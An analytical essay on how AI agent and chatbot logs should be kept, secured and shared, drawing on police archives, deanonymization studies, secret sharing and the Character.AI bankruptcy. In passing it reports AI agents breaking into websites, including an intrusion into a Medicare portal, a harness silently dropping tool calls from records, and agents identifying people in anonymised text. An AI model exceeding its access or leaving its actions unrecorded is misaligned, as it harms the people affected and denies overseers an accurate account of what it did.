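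This can also happen by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness that the researchers ran unmodified, omitted tool calls from its record in 19 of 28 runs. When the model sent several calls at once, the harness rejected them and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection. In all 16 agent frameworks the researchers examined, only the harness wrote the record.

Careful reading is an unreliable way to detect altered records. When the researchers changed one place in each of 115 records, a panel of people caught 37% of the changes. Two language models caught 49%, and a third caught 85% but also raised false alarms on 42% of the unaltered records. The researchers also kept a second log, outside the harness, of what passed between the harness and the model. Comparing the two logs exposed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

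Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that a second writer is necessary. In a hypothetical case, a firm says that a person approves every external email with an attachment. Its agent's signed log passes verification and lists three such emails, but the mail server shows four. If the agent sent the fourth without approval and never logged it, the log would be identical to one from a month in which the agent sent only three, so nobody could tell the two apart by examining the log alone. *Agent Flight Recorder*, a 2026 design for tamper-evident agent logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

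For the benefits office, the second writer could be whoever runs the earnings database. The operator's query log would show whose earnings the agent had requested. The AI provider could also be a second writer, since even under zero data retention it could keep a hash of each exchange without keeping the text. The claimant could then detect a change to the office's log, though a hash could not restore anything the office had deleted.

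### Why removing names is not enough

A tribunal eventually needs the text itself, so someone has to store it. Companies often remove names and contact details first. *AgentDoxx* (2026), a study of how AI agents identify people in anonymised text, describes this as standard practice for releasing large collections of text. Recent experiments suggest that removing these details offers weak protection.

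Anthropic published interviews in which scientists described how they used AI in their research, after removing identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, January 2026), ordinary AI agents with web search linked 6 of 24 interviews to particular scientific works, which in some cases was enough to identify the scientist.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues ran larger tests in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026). In one, they chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed direct identifiers, and an agent then searched the web for the person. In another, they tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. One model turned each user's posts into a short biography, software picked the 100 most similar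 candidates, and two more models chose a match and checked it.

| Test | Correctly identified | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 33 of Anthropic's interviews with scientists | 9 (27%) | 2 wrong names |
| 338 Hacker News users, with web search | 226 (67%) | 25 wrong names |
| 987 LinkedIn profiles, among 89,000 forum users | 45.1% | About 1 in 100 matches wrong |
| The same 987, with an older statistical method | 0.1% | About 1 in 100 matches wrong |

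The web searches cost between $1 and $4 per person. In the two forum tests, users had publicly linked their own accounts, so they were probably easier to find than people trying to hide. The researchers had to judge the interview matches by hand because there were no published answers to check them against. But the models date from 2025, and newer ones will probably do better. People who wrote more were much easier to identify, which matters because a chatbot account may contain years of conversations. In a test on film discussions, with about one match in ten wrong, the method found 3.1% of users whose two sets of posts had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

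*SurrogateShield* (2026) replaces personal details with realistic false ones. In a trial of 100 queries, a language model recovered none of the original details, compared with 1.53% when they were replaced with blank placeholders. But the trial tested only whether the model could recover the missing details, and Lermen and colleagues identified people from what remained. The privacy of the 20 million de-identified chats in the New York Times case therefore still depends on the court's limits on who can read them.

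### When a large archive becomes easy to read

Their size once gave paper archives some protection. At a page a minute, one person would need more than 600 working years to read the 80 million pages in Guatemala's police archive. A secret police force could build a file on someone it already suspected, but could rarely reread everything to find new suspects.

Once someone has scanned the pages, a language model can read them all. If each page came to 500 tokens (word fragments) and a small model cost ten cents per million tokens, reading the whole archive would cost about $4,000. The model could also sort people by categories the original clerks never used, without labelled fields like those in the Afghan payroll system.

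Lermen and colleagues argue that this mainly reduces the effort required, since a skilled investigator could have used the same clues. In a summary of the study, *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen calls restricting access to data the most effective short-term defence. The reduced effort could also help families, because a model could answer in minutes requests that now wait for one overworked employee in Guatemala City. Custodians can no longer count on searches being too much work, so they have to control who can search an archive and why.

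### Encrypting each record separately

Encryption gives the custodian that control, and using a different key for each record also lets the custodian delete records one at a time.

1. When the agent finishes a claim, software creates a random 32-byte key and uses it to encrypt the record.
2. It adds the hash of the encrypted record to the Merkle tree, along with a hash of the key.
3. It sends copies of the encrypted record to several custodians and stores the key elsewhere.
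4. When the retention period ends, the key's holder destroys it.

Destroying the key makes every copy of the record unreadable at once, including forgotten backups. The hash tree still works because the hashes remain. The hash of the key matters because some common encryption methods let a dishonest office prepare a file that decrypts to one text with one key and a different text with another.

The software could also encrypt different parts of a claim with separate keys. Once the claimant's time to appeal had passed, the agency could destroy the key to her diagnosis and keep the keys to the system prompt, tool calls and approval. The record of what the agency did would then stay readable without revealing her diagnosis, provided the software had sorted the text correctly, since a tool call may quote the diagnosis.

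Destroying a key doesn't remove notes or copies that someone made while the record was open, and no technical test can prove that nobody kept another copy of the key. Relying on key destruction can also make it dangerously easy to purge records. South Africa's intelligence service needed months to destroy its paper records, and German archivists are still piecing together what Stasi officers tore up. The keys to a million records take up 32 megabytes, and an official could permanently erase them in about a second.

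### Dividing a key among five custodians

Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, prevents any one official from reading the archive or destroying its key. It splits the key into shares held by different custodians, who must combine a set number of shares to recover it. With five shares and a threshold of three, any three custodians can recover the key, but two can learn nothing about it.

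The method works because it takes three points to determine a curve of the form *s* + *ax* + *bx*². Suppose the key, *s*, is 42. Software randomly chooses 10 for *a* and 3 for *b*, then calculates 42 + 10*x* + 3*x*² with a different *x* for each custodian, repeatedly subtracting 101 from any result above 100 until it is 100 or less.

| Custodian (*x*) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
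| Share | 55 | 74 | 99 | 29 | 66 |

Custodians 1, 2 and 3 can recover the key by calculating 3 × 55 − 3 × 74 + 99, which equals 42. Without the third share, custodians 1 and 2 know only that the key is that share minus 57 (plus 101 if the result is negative). The third share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, so the key is too. A real system uses far larger numbers.

The archive survives if one custodian loses its share in a fire and another loses its share in a bankruptcy. But if three of the five custodians collude, they can read everything, and the other two may never find out. Three can also destroy the archive by erasing their shares, because the remaining two can't recover the key. Requiring more shares to recover the key makes it harder to read the archive secretly but easier to destroy it.

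| Shares needed | Custodians who could secretly read | Custodians who could destroy the key |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |

A government that seized three shares could do whatever three colluding custodians could. If one country's supreme court, national archives and data protection authority each held a share, its government could use a single law to order all three to hand them over, much as the German police did with the Dutch municipalities. So no government should control more than two of the five shares. A country's own tribunals would then need help from at least one custodian abroad, who might refuse, as Britain refused to return its part of the Stasi's foreign intelligence index.

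The custodians also need a safe way to open a single record. With threshold decryption, each custodian uses their share of a master key to do part of the calculation separately, and together they unlock only the key to the record the tribunal needs. If they combined their shares on one computer, whoever ran that computer could copy the master key and open every record. The custodians should also exchange their shares for new ones every few years. Otherwise, a thief could steal three shares over several decades and rebuild the master key.

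None of this restrains an office that kept its own readable copy before the software encrypted the record. Secret sharing protects the outside copy, including after new people take over the office.

### Sealed search

An investigator often needs the answer to a question rather than the whole archive. In a sealed search, an auditor or a language model reads the records in a closed setting and releases only the answer. The staff who search the Stasi files for outside users already do something similar. With AI logs, it could work like this:

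1. An investigator submits a narrow question, such as how many refusals since January had relied on another person's earnings.
2. A judge or independent board approves the question and the form of the answer, for example a number or a list of case references.
3. The custodians unlock the relevant records on a computer with no outside connection.
4. A model reads them and returns the answer, and the computer erases the unlocked text.
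5. The custodians add the question, the answer and the exact model version to a tamper-evident log.

The investigator never sees the claimants' diagnoses, but several answers together can still expose someone. If 12 refused claimants mentioned depression, and the count drops to 11 when the investigator leaves out one woman, the investigator knows she mentioned it. Custodians can refuse questions about small groups, limit how many questions each person asks, or add small random errors to the counts. Random errors would barely affect a count of thousands, but they could make a rare abuse impossible to measure.

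The answer may also be wrong. Dai and colleagues tested three models, which identified the fault in an agent's run in 74% to 91% of cases, but 4% to 15% of the passages the models cited did not exist in the material. Ren and colleagues propose an audit agent for finance that reads only records it cannot change and cites a record for every statement. A court could also have a person open a random sample of the records and measure how often the model had misread them.

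The search must also be run by someone independent of the dispute. OpenAI was not independent when it offered to search its own chats for the news publishers. The computer's operator could secretly copy the text while it is unlocked. Special processors can hide the text from the operator, but researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from them.

The most serious risk is that a sealed search could be used to answer a harmful question. A future government could, for example, get a list of claimants who seem to support the opposition without releasing a single conversation. The law should limit searches to questions about the institution's own conduct, and custodians outside the government's control would also need the right to refuse to provide their shares.

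### Cryptography that has to last for decades

The Dutch files on suspected collaborators stayed closed for 75 years. Encryption methods have not remained trustworthy for nearly that long. RSA, the first practical public-key method, which lets people exchange keys and sign documents without first sharing a secret, dates from 1978. According to SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged people in 2005 to move from RSA to a newer method, elliptic curves. Ten years later it advised those who hadn't moved to save their money for methods that could withstand quantum computers. The US standards agency NIST published the first of these post-quantum standards in 2024.

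On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had discovered mathematical flaws in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security now depends. Both made the discoveries while testing unreleased models. The flaws do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies did not name the methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public. Both had planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in several years, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

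Outsiders have had to guess which cryptographic methods are weak. The NSA listed the methods it wanted operators to find, and from that list Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that common 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already favoured the methods it still permits. An archive has to prepare either way, and what damage it can repair depends on what the cryptography was protecting.

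If a signature method fails in 2032, someone could forge a record and date it 2026. The archive can guard against this by putting the original record and its signature into a new Merkle tree before the old method fails, and giving the root to outsiders. A forger in 2032 could imitate the signature but could not add the forgery to a tree whose root a court had held since 2028. The archive must repeat this whenever a signature or hash method begins to look weak, so somebody has to fund the work for as long as the records matter.

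**Encryption.** The archive can re-encrypt its own copies with a newer method, but it can't do this for a stolen copy. In an advisory that Valsorda quotes, the NSA warns that "adversaries are already collecting encrypted information" to decrypt later. The advisory doesn't single out the methods that encrypt the records themselves, such as AES. But systems often use a public-key method to send the AES key to a custodian, and anyone who recorded that exchange could open the record if that method were broken.

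New records should use a post-quantum method together with an established one, so that an attacker must break both. The archive should also be able to replace either method, because the new ones may weaken too. Anthropic's separate research on lattices, the mathematics behind some post-quantum methods, suggests that one type is weaker than another. According to SMBlog, though, the attack would need a quantum computer larger than the universe.

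Secret sharing offers longer protection if custodians split the records themselves as well as the keys. Two shares of a record reveal nothing about its text, however powerful computers become. Each share is as large as the original, but a million claim records of 50 kilobytes each would need only 250 gigabytes in total across five custodians. The office would have to deliver the shares by courier or over a connection whose encryption would also withstand future computers, because a thief who intercepted three custodians' shares could rebuild every record.

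A record deleted by destroying its encryption key can become readable again if someone keeps an encrypted copy and the encryption method later fails. To delete the claimant's diagnosis, the agency should therefore destroy the key and every encrypted copy it can find.

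## What the cases share, where they differ, and the retention schemes proposed

| Case | What the records covered | Who held them when power changed or a dispute began | Who could read them | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Germany | People under surveillance, and the Stasi's own orders | Citizens' groups, then an independent commissioner | Victims first, under a special law | Truth, vetting and compensation, but few prison terms |
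| Paraguay | Detainees, and dealings with other dictatorships | Police, until a judge stepped in | A former prisoner, by constitutional right | Proof of Operation Condor |
| Guatemala | Police orders and routine paperwork | Police, then the human rights ombudsman | Investigators and families, with no special law | Convictions up to the chief of police |
| South Africa | Security operations | The agencies under suspicion | The same agencies | Great gaps in the truth commission's findings |
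| Greece | Citizens' politics and private lives | The government | Almost nobody | The files could neither harm nor help anyone after the burning |
| Syria | Prisoners, orders and personnel | At first, nobody | Whoever got in | Damaged evidence, and the first trials |
| Dutch population register | Every resident, with religion | The same officials, under occupation | German police, by order | Deportations |
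| Dutch collaboration files | Suspects, most of whom courts never tried | National Archives | Anyone could search the names, but not the files | Suspicion of innocent people |
| Poland | Officers, informers and possible recruits, all in one index | A state institute | Anyone, after a leak | Suspicion of innocent people |
| Afghanistan | Soldiers, police and their relatives | The Taliban | The Taliban | Danger of reprisals, though no proven link to killings |
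| New York Times v. OpenAI | Users' chats | OpenAI, under court order | Lawyers and experts, from a de-identified sample | Evidence for the lawsuit, at a cost to users' privacy |
| Injury and criminal cases | Users' chats, and companies' safety records | Users, families and companies | Whoever had the phone or a court order | Evidence for some users and against others |
| AI agents that broke into websites | The agents' actions | The organisations that ran them | Their own staff | Disclosure, usually after weeks or months |
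| A British minister's ChatGPT use | His official questions | His department | Anyone who asked, under freedom-of-information law | Limited disclosure |

### Redress and harm

Records led to redress only where they survived the handover and someone other than the agency that made them took control. Citizens took control in East Germany, a judge in Paraguay and an ombudsman in Guatemala. South Africa's security agencies kept control of their own files until the election, and the truth commission had to work with the files they left.

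A special law seems to matter less for convictions than one might expect. Guatemala had none, and its courts still imprisoned a police chief. Germany had the most careful law but imprisoned few people, because courts could rarely punish what the Stasi had done. The law did more to protect the people in the files, though even that depends on physical security. Poland had a statute and an institute to apply it, but neither prevented a journalist from obtaining a copy of an index.

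The worst harm came from lists of people. In the Netherlands in 1941 and Afghanistan in 2021, hostile new holders could use the lists to identify targets. The Polish index and the Dutch list of suspected collaborators harmed people differently, because readers saw their names without the documents that might have cleared them. The Stasi files are the main exception. Although they were a huge collection about individuals, they did their subjects more good than harm after the regime fell. That required a special law, hundreds of staff and a ban on using surveillance records against the victims.

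The table can't include archives that disappeared along with every mention of them, so it makes survival look more common than it was. It also misses quiet misuse, because a successor who used old files to blackmail people would have had no reason to announce it. The table therefore can't show how often archives lead to redress.

The comparison also can't cleanly separate the effect of the records from that of the politics. East Germany joined a rich democracy with working courts, which would have helped victims even with a poorer archive. We can safely conclude that a court can't use a record that no longer exists. The value of an independent custodian is less certain, though Guatemala offers some support, because the archive there declined once the government took control.

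### How far chat logs resemble police files

The Stasi secretly compiled files that their subjects could not see, whereas a ChatGPT user writes half of the log herself, usually for her own benefit, and can reread it whenever she likes. She learns little from it about anyone else's conduct, unlike the many East Germans who found out who had betrayed them when they opened their files.

She could learn from the company's side of the record whether software flagged her conversation, who read it and what they decided. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared five chatbot services and found that all reserve the right to have people read conversations, but only Google's Gemini warned users of this in the chat interface. Christakis recommends telling users, where feasible, when a conversation goes to a reviewer, or giving them a log of the kinds of access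 to it, which would be the nearest equivalent to giving a Stasi victim the informer's name.

A chat log can also be more dangerous to its subject than an informer's report. People could dismiss the report as gossip or malice, but a chat log contains the person's own words, and a hostile reader may use them against her even if she was drafting a novel.

The lesson of the police archives applies best to governments that use AI on people. It also applies to companies' own conduct, including their safety scores and their decisions about whether to report a user to the police. A company differs from a state because its customers can usually leave, but the victims of a shooting it might have helped prevent were never its customers, and they can't see its internal records either.

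The analogy with the Stasi files fails for private confidences. The Stasi's notes on people's private lives later helped some of those people, but mainly as proof that the Stasi had wronged them by spying on them, and they would not have needed that proof without the spying. The Dutch population register is a better comparison for ordinary chats, because people gave their details for a harmless purpose and a later holder found another use for them.

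### Character.AI goes to auction

Handovers also happen at companies. Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, went into bankruptcy in October 2026. It offered its models, training data and users' private conversations for sale or license, according to *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026). State attorneys general say the data includes chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

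Some of these users had reason to think nobody else would see their chats. During a test by consumer groups, a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist said, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." The Justice Department's bankruptcy office found a similar assurance and called the company's actual privacy policy "ambiguous", according to *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026).

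On December 2, Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company less than three weeks old, as the winning bidder for its consumer platform in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Character.AI had tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge made it reveal that the backer was an investment firm called Octave Advisors. The bid was worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The cash comes to about $1.18 for each of the 21 million accounts, and the sale also included the app and the models.

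Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the privacy group EPIC, described bankruptcy as a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge", as quoted in EPIC's *AI Weekly*. This slightly overstates the problem, because the court can restrict or block the sale of user data and had yet to hold its hearing in early December. But the privacy ombudsman who is to advise the court started late, on November 18, less than two weeks before the auction.

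The attorneys general asked the judge to exclude the most sensitive data and the models trained on it. Jones explains that deleting the chats might not be enough because a model can retain personal information from its training, and people can sometimes extract it. The Federal Trade Commission has already ordered the owner of a children's weight-loss app and the maker of a photo app to destroy models they had built with improperly obtained data.

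According to the states' filings, Character.AI also told the buyer that it had records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. Those records are evidence of the company's conduct, and regulators may need them for years. The case for keeping them is therefore far stronger than the case for keeping a teenager's conversations with a chatbot character, though a sale can transfer both to the same buyer.

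### Keeping complete logs

The case for complete logs predates today's agents. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) called for audit trails for AI systems and cited aircraft flight recorders as a precedent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, including the plans an agent rejected, so that authorised people can reconstruct everything the agent did. Ezell and colleagues also propose complete logs as the default, but would keep most logs only for a limited initial period.

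The best argument for this position is that nobody knows in advance which record will matter. A Guatemalan police clerk could hardly have guessed that a list of proposed medals would help convict the men on it. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) adds that the party giving an account and the party receiving it may disagree about what is relevant. A benefits office choosing which parts of a log to keep would probably keep what it thought relevant, and a claimant might need the rest.

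An obvious objection to keeping a complete log is that it is dangerous. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls such a log "a high-value target" because it can contain the whole task, the agent's reasoning, other people's personal data and details of the agent's access rights. Organisations may also give this risk too little thought. Only 18% of the practitioners whom Chappidi and colleagues surveyed saw possible re-use of the data as a concern.

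Logs described as complete can also lack the evidence needed to settle a dispute. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives the example of a tool history that shows an agent sent a message but may not show who authorised the recipient, whether the organisation's policy allowed the message, or who could retract it.

Supporters can reply that encryption and strict access rules reduce the danger, and that developers can add the missing facts about authority to the log. This is a good reply for an agent that acts on other people, because the institution running it can pay for those protections and should have to explain itself. The reply is much weaker for a consumer chatbot, because the company's next owner could change the access rules.

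Flight recorders are also a limited precedent. A data recorder typically keeps about the last 25 hours of flight and overwrites anything older. That is enough because people notice a plane crash at once, whereas OpenAI took weeks to find its agent's intrusion into the Medicare portal. Aviation also treats what the crew says differently from what the aircraft does. The crew's voices go on a separate recorder, and US law forbids accident investigators from publishing that audio.

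### Minimising and deleting

The digital rights group EFF took the opposite side in June 2025, criticizing the order that made OpenAI keep deleted chats. It argued that users need a right to delete because companies can sell stored data, hackers can steal it and police can demand it. The model bill by Winters and colleagues takes a milder form of this position by capping how long providers may keep chats.

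The argument holds even if everyone behaves well today. In a separate article, EFF points to "reverse" warrants, which police have used to make technology companies search everyone's data for a lead. Police have sought everyone who was near a certain place at a certain time, or everyone who had typed a particular phrase into a search engine. An archive of chats would be an even better place to look for people who had asked how to get abortion pills or stay safe at a protest. Google complied with the location warrants for years, then made it technically difficult, perhaps impossible, to hand over location data in bulk. This change protects users better than a promise to object to each request.

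But deletion also suits anyone with something to hide, as South Africa's intelligence service understood. Deletion can damage accountability even when the motive is good. Chappidi and colleagues cite a British police force whose face recognition system deleted the images of people it did not recognise. Deleting the images protected passers-by but made it harder to test whether the system treated some groups unfairly.

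EFF accepts "appropriately tailored" orders to preserve evidence, so a court could still save what a particular case needed. This seems about right for consumer chats. It doesn't work for a benefits office or an AI agent on the open internet, because the logs may be deleted before anyone discovers that something went wrong and can ask a court to save them.

### Keeping records by tier

A third approach bases the retention period on how much power the system's user exercises and how much harm the system could do. Several proposals contain parts of it. Indiana's archivists want offices that rely more on AI for decisions to keep more records. *When Agents Act Unwatched* calls for limits on what the records can be used for, role-based access, and a way to extract only the evidence a dispute needs.

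Finance already has a similar system. Ren and colleagues point out that neither US broker-dealer rules nor the EU's AI Act settles whether a trading agent's prompts, retrieved documents, memory changes and reasoning are records the firm must keep. They propose covering all of these under the firm's existing recordkeeping policies. A hospital or police force could extend its own record rules in the same way.

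For the private end of the scale, Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" for subjects such as health. The provider could not use these chats for training or advertising, would keep them only for a strictly limited time, and would let as few staff as possible read them. Encryption would enforce some of this, so users would not have to rely on the company's word.

The tiered approach fits the historical cases best, because it keeps records of official conduct for a long time and lists and confidences for a short time. Its weakness is that someone has to decide which tier each record belongs in. South African officials labelled files "sensitive" to justify destroying them, and an office that chose the tiers for its own records might do the same. Software that sorted conversations by content would have to scan all of them, which is the surveillance that advocates of minimal retention want to prevent.

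The best approach is to classify systems by purpose before anyone uses them. Legislators could require any system used to award benefits, screen job applicants or direct police to keep its logs for a long period, whatever they contain. The EU's list of high-risk uses shows that legislators can write such a list. No one would need to read a private conversation with a general-purpose chatbot to classify it, because the chatbot itself would already be classified.

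This would miss a police chief who plans an unlawful order on his personal account. Catching him by default would mean storing everyone else's conversations too, which isn't justified. Records laws like Indiana's, which still apply when an official uses a personal account, would at least require him to save the exchange. If he didn't, investigators would have to rely on the order itself and the people who received it.

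### What a sample can catch

Some of the disagreement is about quantity, and simple arithmetic helps. The inputs in this section are illustrative.

If a system wrongs someone in 1 of every 100,000 interactions and an auditor keeps a random sample of 300,000, the sample will contain three cases on average. Each record has a 0.99999 chance of being free of the wrong, so the chance that all 300,000 are free of it is 0.99999^300,000, or about 5%. The sample has about a 95% chance of containing at least one case.

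Now suppose the system handles 30 million interactions a year. It would wrong about 300 people, and the sample would include 1 interaction in 100. On average, it would contain the records of three victims. A sample is a good way to discover that a fault exists, but a victim who needs her own record has a 99% chance of not finding it there.

The auditor also has to recognise the wrong. If the reviewing software missed a fifth of cases, the chance of finding at least one would fall to about 91%. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless records, someone would have to check about 3,000 flagged records to find two or three real cases. With three confirmed cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would still run from about 1 in 480,000 to 1 in 34,000.

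A random sample of consumer chats, de-identified and soon deleted, might therefore be enough to show that a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous advice. Such a sample would be a poor substitute for a benefits office's complete files, because each claimant may need to challenge the decision in her own case.

### What storage costs

Storage space is a weaker reason to delete text than companies might suggest. If people have three billion exchanges a day with AI systems and each takes up 4 kilobytes, the total is 12 terabytes a day, or about 4.4 petabytes (4.4 million gigabytes) a year. For comparison, EFF put ChatGPT alone at more than a billion messages a day in mid-2025.

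At two cents per gigabyte a month, storing a year's worth of this text would cost about $88,000 a month. Storing ten years' worth would cost about $880,000 a month, far less than OpenAI is spending to search its agents' old runs.

Storage costs far more for agents that save screenshots, video or whole databases. At 4 megabytes per exchange, storing the same three billion exchanges a day would cost a thousand times as much, or about $88 million a month for one year's records. Chappidi and colleagues cite research in which mobile apps produced gigabytes of audit data within minutes. For such systems it makes sense to keep the commands and a hash of each large file, and to store the files themselves for a shorter time. For text, the main obstacles to retention are security, privacy and the cost of searching the records.

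### Who should hold the records

| Custodian | Could it destroy them? | Could it misuse them? | Could it withhold them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Yes, often just by following its deletion schedule | Yes, for training or advertising, or by selling them | Yes, even from people who are suing it |
| Government | Yes, especially before it loses power | Yes, with police powers to act on what it reads | Yes, by citing secrecy or the privacy of its own agents |
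| Court | Unlikely during a case, but it may not keep them afterwards | Less likely, though each side's lawyers may read a great deal | From the public, but less easily from the parties |
| Independent archive | Unlikely while the law protects it | Yes, if someone leaks an index | Yes, if it has too few staff to answer requests |
| User | Yes, on purpose or by losing a phone | Yes, if the log contains other people's data | Yes, including from someone the user has harmed |
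| Several together | Only if enough of them fail or agree | Only if enough of them collude | Yes, if enough of them refuse |

A company is a convenient custodian because it already has the records, but it is often the party whose conduct is in question. Governments have the same conflict of interest and greater power to hurt people. A court is much safer, but it normally gets involved only after a dispute has begun, and it lacks the staff and mandate to store a country's AI logs for decades. An independent archive is therefore the best single custodian for official records. Guatemala's experience suggests that such an archive needs secure funding as much as legal independence.

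*Right to History* argues that when someone runs an agent on her own computer, where no provider controls the log, the record of what the agent did should belong to her. She could then prove what it had done with her data. This is attractive for private use, and having her own copy of the office's log would also have helped the benefits claimant. It works badly when the user is the wrongdoer, because a man who used an agent to stalk someone would have sole control of the evidence.

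Dividing control among several custodians, who hold either shares of a key or separate encrypted copies, protects best against destruction and misuse. It is also the slowest arrangement and the easiest to obstruct, since each custodian needs staff who will answer a tribunal's request. When records begin in different organisations, one organisation's entries must also be matched with another's. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes BlockA2A, a design in which organisations anchor their logs to a shared ledger so that none is the sole custodian, but the design does not solve this matching problem. The Singapore Consensus would make whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for keeping the logs coherent, and that operator may be the company a victim wants to sue.
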